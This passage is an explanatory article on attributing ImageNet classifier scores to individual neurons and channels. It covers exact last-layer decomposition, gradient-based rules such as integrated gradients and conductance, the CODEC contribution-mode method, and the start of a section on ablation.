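# Attributing an Image Classifier's Predictions to Individual Neurons and Channels

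## Neurons, channels and the parts of an explanation

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "digital clock", "cauliflower" or "Labrador retriever". Convolutional neural networks, the standard design for most of the 2010s, compute these scores by applying many small filters to the image in successive layers. Training sets the filters automatically, so nobody chooses what each one responds to, and the scores come with no explanation.

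One way to explain a classifier's score is to divide it into contributions from the network's internal parts. For example, one part might add 1.2 and another subtract 0.5. Researchers call this attribution. It requires parts that can be assigned contributions and, for people to understand the result, a description of what each part responds to.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 positions with a red, a green and a blue value at each. A filter is a small block of weights, say three positions wide and three high, and as deep as the grid it runs over. The network lays the filter on one patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again. The sum is large wherever the patch matches the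 filter's pattern. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For filter $F_c$ with bias $\beta_c$, running over a grid $g$ whose sheets carry the index $d$, the value at position $(x,y)$ is

$$a_c(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\ \beta_c+\sum_{i,j,d}F_c(i,j,d)\,g_d(x+i,\,y+j)\Big).$$

Each filter produces one grid of such values. That grid is a channel, a single value in it is a neuron, and the number a neuron takes on a given image is its activation. (Many papers also call a whole channel a "neuron" or a "unit".) In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's output as a cube, with image positions along two sides and channels along the third. Since the same filter runs at every position, all the neurons in a channel respond to the same pattern and differ only in where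 they respond to it. For this reason, researchers usually name channels rather than individual neurons.

Each filter in a layer covers all the channels of the layer below, so a three-by-three filter above 64 channels has 576 weights. The filter combines the patterns that those channels detect into new ones. In the network that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* examines, early layers respond to edges, and later layers respond to more complex shapes and parts of objects.

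Most of the evidence in this field comes from one dataset and two networks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, but in practice the name means the 1,000-class subset used in the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images for this subset. InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is the 22-layer network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for the competition and describe in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). ResNet-50 is the 50-layer member of a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The family's distinctive feature is a set of shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Both networks are old for classifiers,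 but researchers still study their internals. For example, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates descriptions for channels in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50.

By the last convolutional layer, the grids have shrunk to 7 by 7. InceptionV1 has 1,024 channels there, and ResNet-50 has 2,048, or about 100,000 neurons. Global average pooling then replaces each grid with its mean. Lin and colleagues (2013) proposed this step in *Network In Network* for a network with exactly one final channel per class, so that the mean of the "cauliflower" channel would be the cauliflower score. InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 instead put a linear layer after the pooling. Szegedy and colleagues added InceptionV1's linear layer mostly to make the network easy to adapt to other sets of labels, and did not expect it to have a major effect. It has a large effect on explaining a prediction, because the final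 channels no longer correspond to single classes. Each channel contributes to all 1,000 scores, with a separate weight for each.

The linear layer's output score for each class is called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that sum to one, $P_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence. They add that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely. A class's probability can therefore rise while the evidence for it stays the same, which is a good reason to explain the logit rather than the probability.

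### Where the evidence lies and what it is

A familiar way to explain a prediction is to lay a heatmap over the photograph, bright on the pixels that mattered most. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how little a heatmap can explain. A network estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. Its estimates differ for a small child, an adult of about thirty and someone over sixty, but all three heatmaps highlight the same region around the eyes. When the researchers examined the channels involved, they interpreted the child's as representing large irises and round eyes, and the oldest person's as representing heavy wrinkles and tear sacs.

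Their other example is a bird called a Northern Flicker. The heatmap highlights its head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered, or how the head compares in importance with the plumage. Breaking the same prediction down by channel shows that it depends on "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and a pattern of elongated dots and stripes, and that the dotted texture contributes most. Someone who saw only the heatmap would probably have concluded that the head mattered most.

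A channel-level explanation is supposed to fill this gap. For every channel it lists, it makes two claims:

- channel *c* contributed *r* to the score;
- channel *c* stands for concept *K*, a property of images that a person can recognise and name.

An explanation needs to name the concept each neuron or channel responds to, because otherwise it is only a list of index numbers. It also needs to give each one's contribution to the prediction. Otherwise it lists everything the network can respond to without showing what mattered for this image.

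The two claims rest on very different evidence, since the number *r* is calculated from the network itself, while the name *K* is chosen by a person or another model after looking at images to which the channel responds strongly. Achtibat and colleagues treat a channel's contribution as the importance of its concept, based on earlier work suggesting that channels encode recognisable concepts, and they acknowledge that "red spot" and "black eyes" are their own subjective readings of the examples. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises doubts about both claims in its own displays, questioning whether a channel keeps a consistent meaning from one image to the next and whether any existing attribution method can be trusted.

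Some channels have no single clear meaning. *Feature Visualization* shows a channel of InceptionV1 that is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to apparently unrelated concepts, in this case cats, foxes and cars. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* contrasts a channel whose strongest responses share a consistent pattern with one whose strongest responses do not. There are also no known correct answers for checking the two claims together. *CE-FAM* (2025), a method that ties each concept to several channels at once, evaluates its concept contributions for ResNet-50 by visual inspection of an example image, because no ground truth for such contributions is available.

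### The last layer, where the split is exact

In one place the number *r* needs no method at all. Write $\bar a_c$ for the mean activation of final channel $c$ over its $N$ positions (49 in both networks), $w_{k,c}$ for the weight that connects the channel to class $k$, and $b_k$ for the bias of that class. The linear layer computes

$$z_k=b_k+\sum_c w_{k,c}\,\bar a_c,\qquad \bar a_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}a_c(x,y).$$

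This is already a sum with one term per channel. The contribution of channel $c$ to class $k$ is its term, $r_{k,c}=w_{k,c}\,\bar a_c$, and the terms plus the bias give the logit with nothing left over. Set one final channel to zero and the logit changes by exactly that term. (InceptionV1 also has a dropout step between pooling and the linear layer, which randomly silences activations, but only during training.)

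Take a toy classifier for "digital clock" with three final channels and a bias of zero.

| | Weight | Mean activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Channel 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Channel 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit | | | 3.1 |

Channel 1 contributes most of the clock score, channel 2 contributes a good part of it, and channel 3 lowers it. In ResNet-50, as in the toy example, the sign of a contribution depends only on the weight, because each block ends with a ReLU and the final activations are therefore never negative. A final channel with a positive weight for a class can raise that class's logit or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it.

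The same sum also yields a heatmap. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped the order of summation, so that the total runs over positions first:

$$z_k=b_k+\sum_{x,y}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_c w_{k,c}\,a_c(x,y)\Big).$$

The bracket is the evidence for class $k$ at one position, and plotting it gives what they call a class activation map. (They sum over positions instead of averaging as the formula above does, which only rescales the map, and they set the bias to zero because it has little or no effect on accuracy.) The maps locate objects well. On the ImageNet localisation test, a version of InceptionV1 trained without boxes drawn around objects reached a top-5 error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network that did train on boxes.

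So at this layer the heatmap and the list of channels add up the same neuron contributions, the heatmap by position and the list by channel. Suppose each channel of the toy has two neurons, one for the left half of the photograph and one for the right, with activations of 2.4 and 0 in channel 1, 0.4 and 1.2 in channel 2, and 0.2 and 0.8 in channel 3. The means are those in the table. The left half then supplies 2.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.6 and the right half 0 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which again makes 3.1. The heatmap is bright on the left and dim on the right, but it doesn't show that the right is dim because a negative term partly cancels a fairly strong positive one. The list of channels doesn't show that three quarters of channel 2's contribution came from the right.

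Channel 2 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower, which are ImageNet classes. If the photograph shows a clock on the left of a kitchen counter and a cauliflower on the right, most of the channel's contribution of 1.2 may well have come from the cauliflower. The channel contributed 1.2 whichever object activated it, so we can't conclude that the clock contributed 1.2, even if the sum is exact.

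Two smaller qualifications apply even to the number. First, it measures each channel against a baseline of zero, meaning no response. Measuring against the channel's average over many images would give different contributions from the same weights, and they would add up just as exactly to a different total. Second, the number concerns one logit, while the prediction depends on how the logits compare. If the toy example had a second class, "digital watch", with the same weight of 1.5 on channel 2, the channel would add 1.2 to both scores and would not help distinguish a clock from a watch. So "why a clock?" and "why a clock and not a watch?" can have different answers. To answer the second question, the difference between the logits for classes $k$ and $j$ can be split just as exactly, with channel $c$ contributing $(w_{k,c}-w_{j,c})\,\bar a_c$.

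### Why earlier layers have no such split

One layer further back, the logit is no longer a plain sum of channel contributions. A channel there has no weight for "digital clock" and affects the logit only through the layers above it. Those layers contain ReLUs, which pass a sum on or set it to zero depending on the activations of all the other channels.

A neuron's weights determine its output but not how to divide that output among its inputs. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ from two channels below it outputs 1.3 when their activations are $a=1.5$ and $b=0.8$. If both channels start at zero, switching on $a$ first raises the output to 0.5, and switching on $b$ adds the remaining 0.8. Switching on $b$ first leaves the output at zero, because 0.8 − 1 is negative, so $a$ then gets credit for the whole 1.3. The credit due to $a$ is therefore 0.5 or 1.3, depending on the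 order. Removing each channel on its own does not settle the division either, because removing $a$ lowers the output by 1.3 and removing $b$ lowers it by 0.8, and these losses add up to 2.1, which is more than the neuron's output.

ResNet-50's shortcuts add each block's input to its output. Sums are easy to split, but He and colleagues apply a ReLU after each addition, which makes the result harder to split. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) addresses this problem in a ResNet from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and concludes that the network's output cannot be split into a sum of contributions from each layer. The paper instead splits only the end of the network, from the neurons of the last layer through the pooling step to the output.

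It is less clear how much this obstacle matters in practice. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats attribution between adjacent layers as safe because the mapping between them is essentially linear, but says that over longer distances the result can depend on the path, as it did for $a$ and $b$. It judges from experience that this dependence does not dominate for high-level channels near the output, but gives no measurement. *FaCT* (2025) takes a more radical approach and builds a model whose logits split faithfully into contributions from concepts. Concept activations can also be split into contributions from concepts in earlier layers. In one example, an early "curve" concept contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

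For an ordinary network that is already trained, the remaining option is to adopt a rule for sharing credit. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this for selected blocks throughout ResNet-50. Its standard rule is integrated gradients, under which the contributions of a layer's neurons sum to the output. The paper adds these contributions up over positions to get one number per channel for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It also tries two other rules, and under all three the contributions occupy fewer positions in the image than the activations do.

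## Contribution: the share of a score credited to a channel

At the last layer of ResNet-50, a channel's contribution is its weight times its mean activation. Earlier layers need a rule for sharing credit. For a given image, class and layer, the rule assigns each neuron $j$ a signed contribution $r_j$. A channel's contribution is the sum of $r_j$ over its neurons. A rule is complete if the contributions of the whole layer add up to the logit, or to the logit minus its value at a baseline.

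### Why activation is not contribution

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so an activation can't show whether a channel raised or lowered the score. A list of the most active channels therefore can't replace the rule. In the toy clock classifier, channel 3 has a weight of −1.0. If an image gave it a mean activation of 3.0, it could easily be the most active of the three channels, but it would lower the clock score by 3.0.

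In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander and colleagues use two terms from neuroscience to distinguish activation from contribution. A neuron's receptive field is what it responds to in the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Activation reflects only the receptive field, while contribution depends on both.

A channel's activation is a poor substitute for its contribution. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) switched off channels of InceptionV1 one at a time on 100 ImageNet images and measured how far the top logit fell. Among the ten most active channels for each image, the correlation between activation and the fall was only 0.07.

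In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) kept some of the 4,096 neurons in a late layer of VGG16, an older 16-layer classifier, and set the rest to zero. They did this for one class at a time and measured how many images of that class the network still recognised. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the full network when chosen by a gradient measure, whereas at least half were needed when the most active neurons were chosen. For "chainsaw", the full network recognised 14% of the images, compared with 21% for the best subset chosen by activation and 71% for the best subset chosen by the gradient measure.

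### Activation times gradient

Write $h$ for the activations of a layer and $G(h)$ for the logit that the layers above compute from them. The gradient $\partial G/\partial h_j$ is the slope of the logit with respect to neuron $j$, or how fast the logit rises as that activation increases slightly. The simplest rule multiplies the slope by the neuron's distance from a baseline $h'$, which is usually zero:

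$$r_j=(h_j-h'_j)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}(h).$$

If the slope were constant from the baseline to $h$, this product would be exactly the change in the logit due to neuron $j$. The slope is constant at the last layer, so the rule reproduces the exact split there. The rule requires only one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

In earlier layers the slope changes. Suppose the layers above compute $y=\min(h,1)$, so the output rises with $h$ up to 1 and then stays there. At $h=2$ the slope is 0, so activation times gradient gives 0, even though removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation. The rule can also give too much credit. If $y=\max(0,h-1)$ and $h=1.1$, the slope is 1, so the rule gives 1.1, but the output is only 0.1.

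The rule is therefore not complete in general. In ReLU networks, the biases account for the difference. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that without biases, input times gradient adds up exactly to the output. With biases, the sum must also include each bias times its gradient. In the overshooting example, the bias is −1 and its gradient is 1, so the sum becomes 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, which is correct. In the saturated example, a ReLU network could compute $\min(h,1)$ as $1-\max(0,1-h)$, and the whole output of 1 would then be credited to the outer bias. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) applies this accounting layer by layer, with separate attributions for activity and biases.

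This restores the total but doesn't help much to explain a prediction, because a bias is the same for every photograph and the credit it receives isn't assigned to any channel.

### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a different remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Instead of taking the slope only at the end point, they average it along a path. They start from a baseline image, for example a black one, move in a straight line to the photograph, and average the gradient at each pixel on the way. The same procedure works on a hidden layer, with activations in place of pixels:

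$$r_j=(h_j-h'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

For $y=\min(h,1)$ at $h=2$, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output. For $y=\max(0,h-1)$ at $h=1.1$, the slope is 1 only between $h=1$ and $h=1.1$, so the contribution is 0.1.

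Integrated gradients is complete because of the chain rule. At each point on the path, the logit changes at a rate equal to a sum over all neurons, where each neuron's term is the logit's derivative with respect to its activation times the rate at which that activation changes. Integrating this sum along the path gives $G(h)-G(h')$, and each neuron's contribution is the integral of its own term.

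Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so completeness holds only approximately. With ten steps, the saturated example gives between 0.8 and 1.0, depending on which slope the software assigns to the corner at $h=1$.

### Conductance

A straight line between two sets of activations may pass through combinations that no image would produce. Dhamdhere and colleagues keep the path in pixel space instead, and let the network compute the hidden activations at each point. They define the conductance of a neuron as the part of the pixels' integrated gradients that flows through it:

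$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the logit as a function of the image, $x_i$ is a pixel value and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline image. Conductance is complete at every hidden layer, with a total of $F(x)-F(x')$.

The formula looks expensive, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their studies to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that the sum over pixels collapses. Each pixel moves at the constant speed $x_i-x'_i$, so by the chain rule the sum of $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ over all pixels is simply the speed at which $h_j$ changes. That leaves

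$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\Big|_{s}\big(h_j^{(s)}-h_j^{(s-1)}\big),$$

where $h_j^{(s)}$ is the activation at step $s$ of $n$. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along a curve instead of a straight line. To compute it, one records the activations at each step, multiplies each change by the current slope, and adds up the products.

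Biases can keep channels active even on a black image, so using that image as the baseline differs from using zero activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the black image and 0.5 on the photograph, and the slope is 1 throughout. Its conductance is −1.5, but its contribution relative to a baseline of zero activation would be +0.5.

### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues leave out the multiplication by activation. Their measure, internal influence, is the average slope over a chosen distribution $P$ of images:

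$$\chi_j=\int\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\Big|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx.$$

If $P$ is a single image, the measure is the ordinary gradient. If $P$ covers all images of one class, the measure picks out neurons that matter to the class as a whole. If $P$ is spread evenly along the line from a baseline image to the photograph, the measure resembles integrated gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues used this last version in their comparisons.

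Internal influence measures sensitivity and does not divide up the score, so it isn't complete. In the toy clock classifier, it gives the weights 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 instead of the contributions 2.4, 1.2 and −0.5. Its sign can also differ from the direction in which a neuron moved the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit that feeds straight into the output and goes from 0 to −1. The output falls by 1, but the unit's influence is +1.

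The neuron $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, with $a=1.5$, $b=0.8$ and an output of 1.3, shows how far these rules can diverge.

| Rule | Path | Baseline | Complete? | Score for *a* | Score for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | None, slope at the image only | Usually zero activation | Only without biases | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients on the layer | Straight line between activations | Chosen activations, often zero | Yes | 0.85 | 0.45 |
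| Conductance | Straight line between images | An image, often black | Yes | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Internal influence | Average over chosen images | Optional | No | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The conductance row assumes that both channels are inactive on the black image and that, as the photograph fades in, $a$ reaches its full activation before $b$ becomes active. The influence row averages over the same straight line as the integrated gradients row. Channel $a$ ranks first under two of the rules and second under conductance, and it ties with $b$ under internal influence.

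Some of these differences disappear when the layers above have no biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that input times gradient then equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline, so a single backward pass computes integrated gradients exactly.

### Choices that change the numbers

After choosing a rule, a user still has to decide which score, or difference between scores, to explain. To find out why VGG16 labelled photographs "sports car" and not "convertible", Leino and colleagues measured influence on the difference between the two class scores. The most influential channel in one middle layer responded mostly to the region around the car's hard top. When they explained "sports car" alone, the top two channels responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which a convertible also has. Shrikumar and colleagues compare a class with all the classes at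 once by subtracting a neuron's mean contribution across classes from its contribution to that class. A neuron that raises every logit equally then gets a contribution of zero.

The baseline can matter just as much. In the saturated example, moving it from 0 to 1.5 changes the contribution from 1 to 0, because the output is already at its ceiling when the path begins. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists all zeros, the data average, training samples and blurred images as common choices. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's output is close to zero, so that the contributions account for nearly the whole score.

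Under a complete rule, contributions add up to the same total at every layer that the whole signal passes through, so these layers are alternative ways of dividing one score. Adding contributions from five of them would count the score five times. In ResNet-50, the whole signal passes through the output of each block, but not through a convolutional layer inside a block, because the shortcut carries part of the signal around it.

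Finally, summing over positions can hide large contributions that cancel. Suppose an edge-detecting channel has four active positions, with contributions of +1.5 and +0.9 on the object and −1.2 and −1.1 in the background. Its net contribution is +0.1, the same as that of a channel with one faint response contributing +0.1, although the first channel raised the score by 2.4 and lowered it by 2.3. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately avoids this problem, but only if the contributions are split by sign before they are summed. Splitting after the summation would give the first channel a positive part of 0.1 and no negative part.

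### Contribution decomposition in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues' method, CODEC (contribution decomposition), computes every channel's contribution on each of the 50,000 validation images, then looks for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. They take the top logit as the target and use ten steps for the integral. They derive one version with a straight path in activations and another with a straight path in pixels, and adopt the pixel path because each channel's contribution then also divides completely among the pixels. Their formula is the same as conductance, though they trace it to earlier work on models of the retina. Processing all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

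To compare the channel contributions in each block with the corresponding activations, they used the Hoyer index, a measure of sparsity. For a list $r$ of $n$ channel values, it is

$$S=\frac{\sqrt n-\|r\|_1/\|r\|_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $\|r\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 if all channels are equally strong and 1 if only one channel is not zero. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, and they became sparser with depth. So many channels respond to an image without doing much for the top class, and a list of the main contributors can be shorter than a list of the most active channels.

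Melander and colleagues also summed each channel's positive and negative positions separately. In early layers the two sums were highly correlated, so a channel that raised the score a lot in some places also lowered it a lot in others. The correlation weakened steadily with depth, which means that net contributions hide the most information in early layers. Their hypothesis, which they didn't test, is that edges and textures are strongly correlated across an image, and that early channels may need to push in both directions to remove this redundancy, as some cells in the retina do.

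Capturing 95% of the variance in the class averages required more principal components, or independent patterns of variation, for contributions than for activations. The number rose with depth for both. The network therefore uses its channels in more varied ways than the activations suggest.

#### Modes

To find channels that work together, CODEC trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few patterns. An encoder takes the list $c$ of channel contributions for one image, turns it into a list $z$ of loadings, and sets every loading below a threshold to zero. A dictionary $D$ then rebuilds the contributions as $\hat c=Dz$, and training minimises the squared error $\|c-Dz\|^2$. Each column of $D$ is a mode, a fixed pattern of weights over the channels, and its loading measures how strongly that mode is present in the image.

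The standard setting has three times as many modes as channels. The modes can't have negative weights and cover only positive contributions, so they describe how channels support a class but not how they count against it. The paper says in one place that positive and negative contributions are separated before summing over positions, and in another that they are separated afterward. The edge-detecting channel above would enter as 2.4 if they are separated before summing and 0.1 if after. On average the reconstruction explained 85% of the variance in contributions, and an autoencoder trained on activations did about equally well, at 84%.

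Training uses no class labels. Afterwards, Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's loadings with whether each image belonged to a given class. Contribution modes correlated with classes more strongly than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network, and more strongly than single channels did. The mode that best matched "panda" also resembled the average contribution pattern of panda images, with a correlation of 0.6. The results changed little with the random seed or the strength of the sparsity penalty, but they were worse when the dictionary was no larger than the number of channels.

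Some modes were shared between classes. Two modes in the seventh layer correlated strongly with "violin". When the researchers traced them back to the pixels, they recognised features such as shiny wood and hands, which also appeared in images from other classes.

#### Removing and keeping channels

Melander and colleagues next tested whether the network uses a mode to recognise a class, since correlation alone does not prove this. For each class, they took the mode most correlated with it and either removed the mode's top-weighted channels or kept only those channels. They measured accuracy on the class as a fraction of the original accuracy, and used another class, chosen at random, as a control.

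Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that correlated most with the class "black widow", sharply reduced accuracy on black widows and hardly changed accuracy on other classes. When only those channels were kept, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, channels chosen from contribution modes were more effective than channels chosen from activation modes, and fewer had to be removed before the network completely stopped recognising a class. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks.

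The approach also worked for "dog", which isn't itself an ImageNet class. The researchers combined all modes whose correlation with "dog", across all breeds, exceeded 0.2. Removing the corresponding channels in layers 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left its classification of other classes largely intact. Keeping only those channels had the opposite effect.

These results are strong evidence for using contributions instead of activations, but weaker evidence for integrated gradients in particular, because the removal tests compare contribution modes with activation modes and don't compare different contribution rules. Explaining the difference between the top two logits instead of the top logit alone gave similar sparsity. The autoencoder explained more than 85% of the variance in the four layers tested.

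CODEC transfers less well to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and have no convolutional channels. Contributions in the transformer ViT-B were again sparser than activations, but removing the selected units had a weaker effect than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of ViT-B, removing the most prominent units of a class's activation mode hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself, so the units most active for a class seemed to contribute negatively to it.

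Melander and colleagues also analysed small convolutional models of the retina. The combination of modes active at a given moment determined which visual pattern a model cell was sensitive to.

### When the rules disagree

A different attribution rule would have produced a different list of channels. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those explanations ranked input features, but channel rankings also differ between methods, and the method that appears best varies from test to test.

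Dhamdhere and colleagues ran two such tests on InceptionV1, one of which is the removal test described above. In the other, they chose the highest-scoring channels for a set of five classes, trained a simple linear classifier on those channels alone, and measured its accuracy on new images. The accuracies below combine results from four sets of classes.

| Rule | Correlation with removal | Accuracy with 5 channels | Accuracy with 20 channels |
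|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Activation times gradient does best on the removal test, and conductance does best on the classification test. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the first result because removing one channel at a time is almost the same as measuring a slope, which favours a rule based on the slope at the image. This is fair, but it also weakens the removal test as evidence for conductance. The difference between conductance and internal influence is clearer. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels changed the predicted class, while removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

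Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference between conductance and activation times gradient in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' contributions. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for activation times gradient. They still advise against activation times gradient in most cases because of saturation. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, had a much lower average error of 145.7. It is also complete, but it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function if their internal structure differs.

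#### Choosing by axioms

One way to choose a rule for computing contributions is to decide in advance which properties they must have. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that completeness keeps contributions at the right scale and with the right sign, and they blame internal influence's failures on its lack of completeness. On a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, internal influence had a correlation of −0.43 with the effects of removal, compared with 0.88 for conductance. They describe conductance as a natural extension of integrated gradients but do not claim that it is the only acceptable rule.

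Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was unique, but later researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom (2023) repairs the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity, the requirement that an irrelevant input receives no attribution, and a condition on symmetry and monotonicity.

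Leino and colleagues find the insistence on completeness "difficult to get behind", because influence and attribution are different quantities and only attribution is supposed to add up to a total. They add that game theorists have long measured the power of individual voters, and that some of their indices aren't complete either. Leino and colleagues' own axioms require, among other things, that a measure match the coefficients of a linear model and ignore how the network behaves outside the chosen distribution of images. The average gradient is the only measure that satisfies all of their axioms. Ignoring behavior outside the distribution is an advantage over integrated gradients, whose path runs through dimmed photographs that may not have appeared in the network's training data. But if reasonable axioms lead to two different rules, axioms alone can't decide between them.

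*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the class of possible models is moderately rich, complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and changing one with zero attribution may still affect it. The theorem describes the worst case over many possible models. It is about input features, but the same caution applies to hidden layers because each one is the input to the layers above it.

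The saturated example illustrates the same point. At $h=2$, integrated gradients gives the neuron a contribution of 1, even though slightly increasing or decreasing $h$ doesn't change the output. Activation times gradient, which gives 0, is the better choice for measuring the effect of a slight change, while integrated gradients is better for measuring how much of the output would vanish without the neuron.

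#### Choosing by the question

Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods compute different quantities. They trace the disagreements to choices such as the baseline, the path and what it means for a feature to be absent, and they want researchers to report those choices with every result. These choices explain why two lists of channels differ, but to decide which list to rely on, a user has to specify what it is for.

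Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) define the purpose of contribution scores as predicting what happens when parts of the network are switched off (*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*). They switched off random sets of 5% of ResNet-50's 22,720 convolutional filters and compared the change in the output with the change each method's scores predicted. Conductance and internal influence both predicted it poorly. Scores measured by switching off one filter at a time had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual change. Their own method, COAR, fits its scores to the results of many random removals and reached 0.65.

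Tests of this kind can also distinguish between rules that look equally good in theory. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with RelP, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used each rule to choose a small set of neurons that could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. In almost all settings, RelP did better with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten. RelP is also complete, so the result is evidence against the ten-step approximation, not against completeness. CODEC also uses ten steps, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on its ResNet-50 contributions.

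## Importance by removal: switching channels off

Contribution rules divide up the score of the network as it is. Another way to judge a channel is to switch it off and see how the network does without it. Researchers fix the channel's output so that it no longer depends on the image, leave every weight alone, and run the network again. This is ablation. Let $N$ be the set of all channels and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ still work. The importance of channel $c$ is then

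$$I_c=V(N)-V(N\setminus\{c\}).$$

If performance is measured as the logit on one photograph, the drop from zeroing a last-layer channel is exactly that channel's contribution. Most studies instead measure accuracy over thousands of images, and a channel's importance can then differ from its contribution. Channel 2 of the toy classifier, for example, adds a lot to the clock score, but if it adds as much to the watch score, its importance for telling clocks from watches is zero. A channel that contributes only 0.1 can be important if the decision is close. Importance can also be negative, because a network sometimes recognises a class better after losing a channel.

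### What to put in the channel's place

An ablated channel still passes a number to the next layer. Zero ablation sets that number to 0, mean ablation sets it to the channel's average activation over many images, and resampled ablation sets it to the channel's activation on another image, chosen at random.

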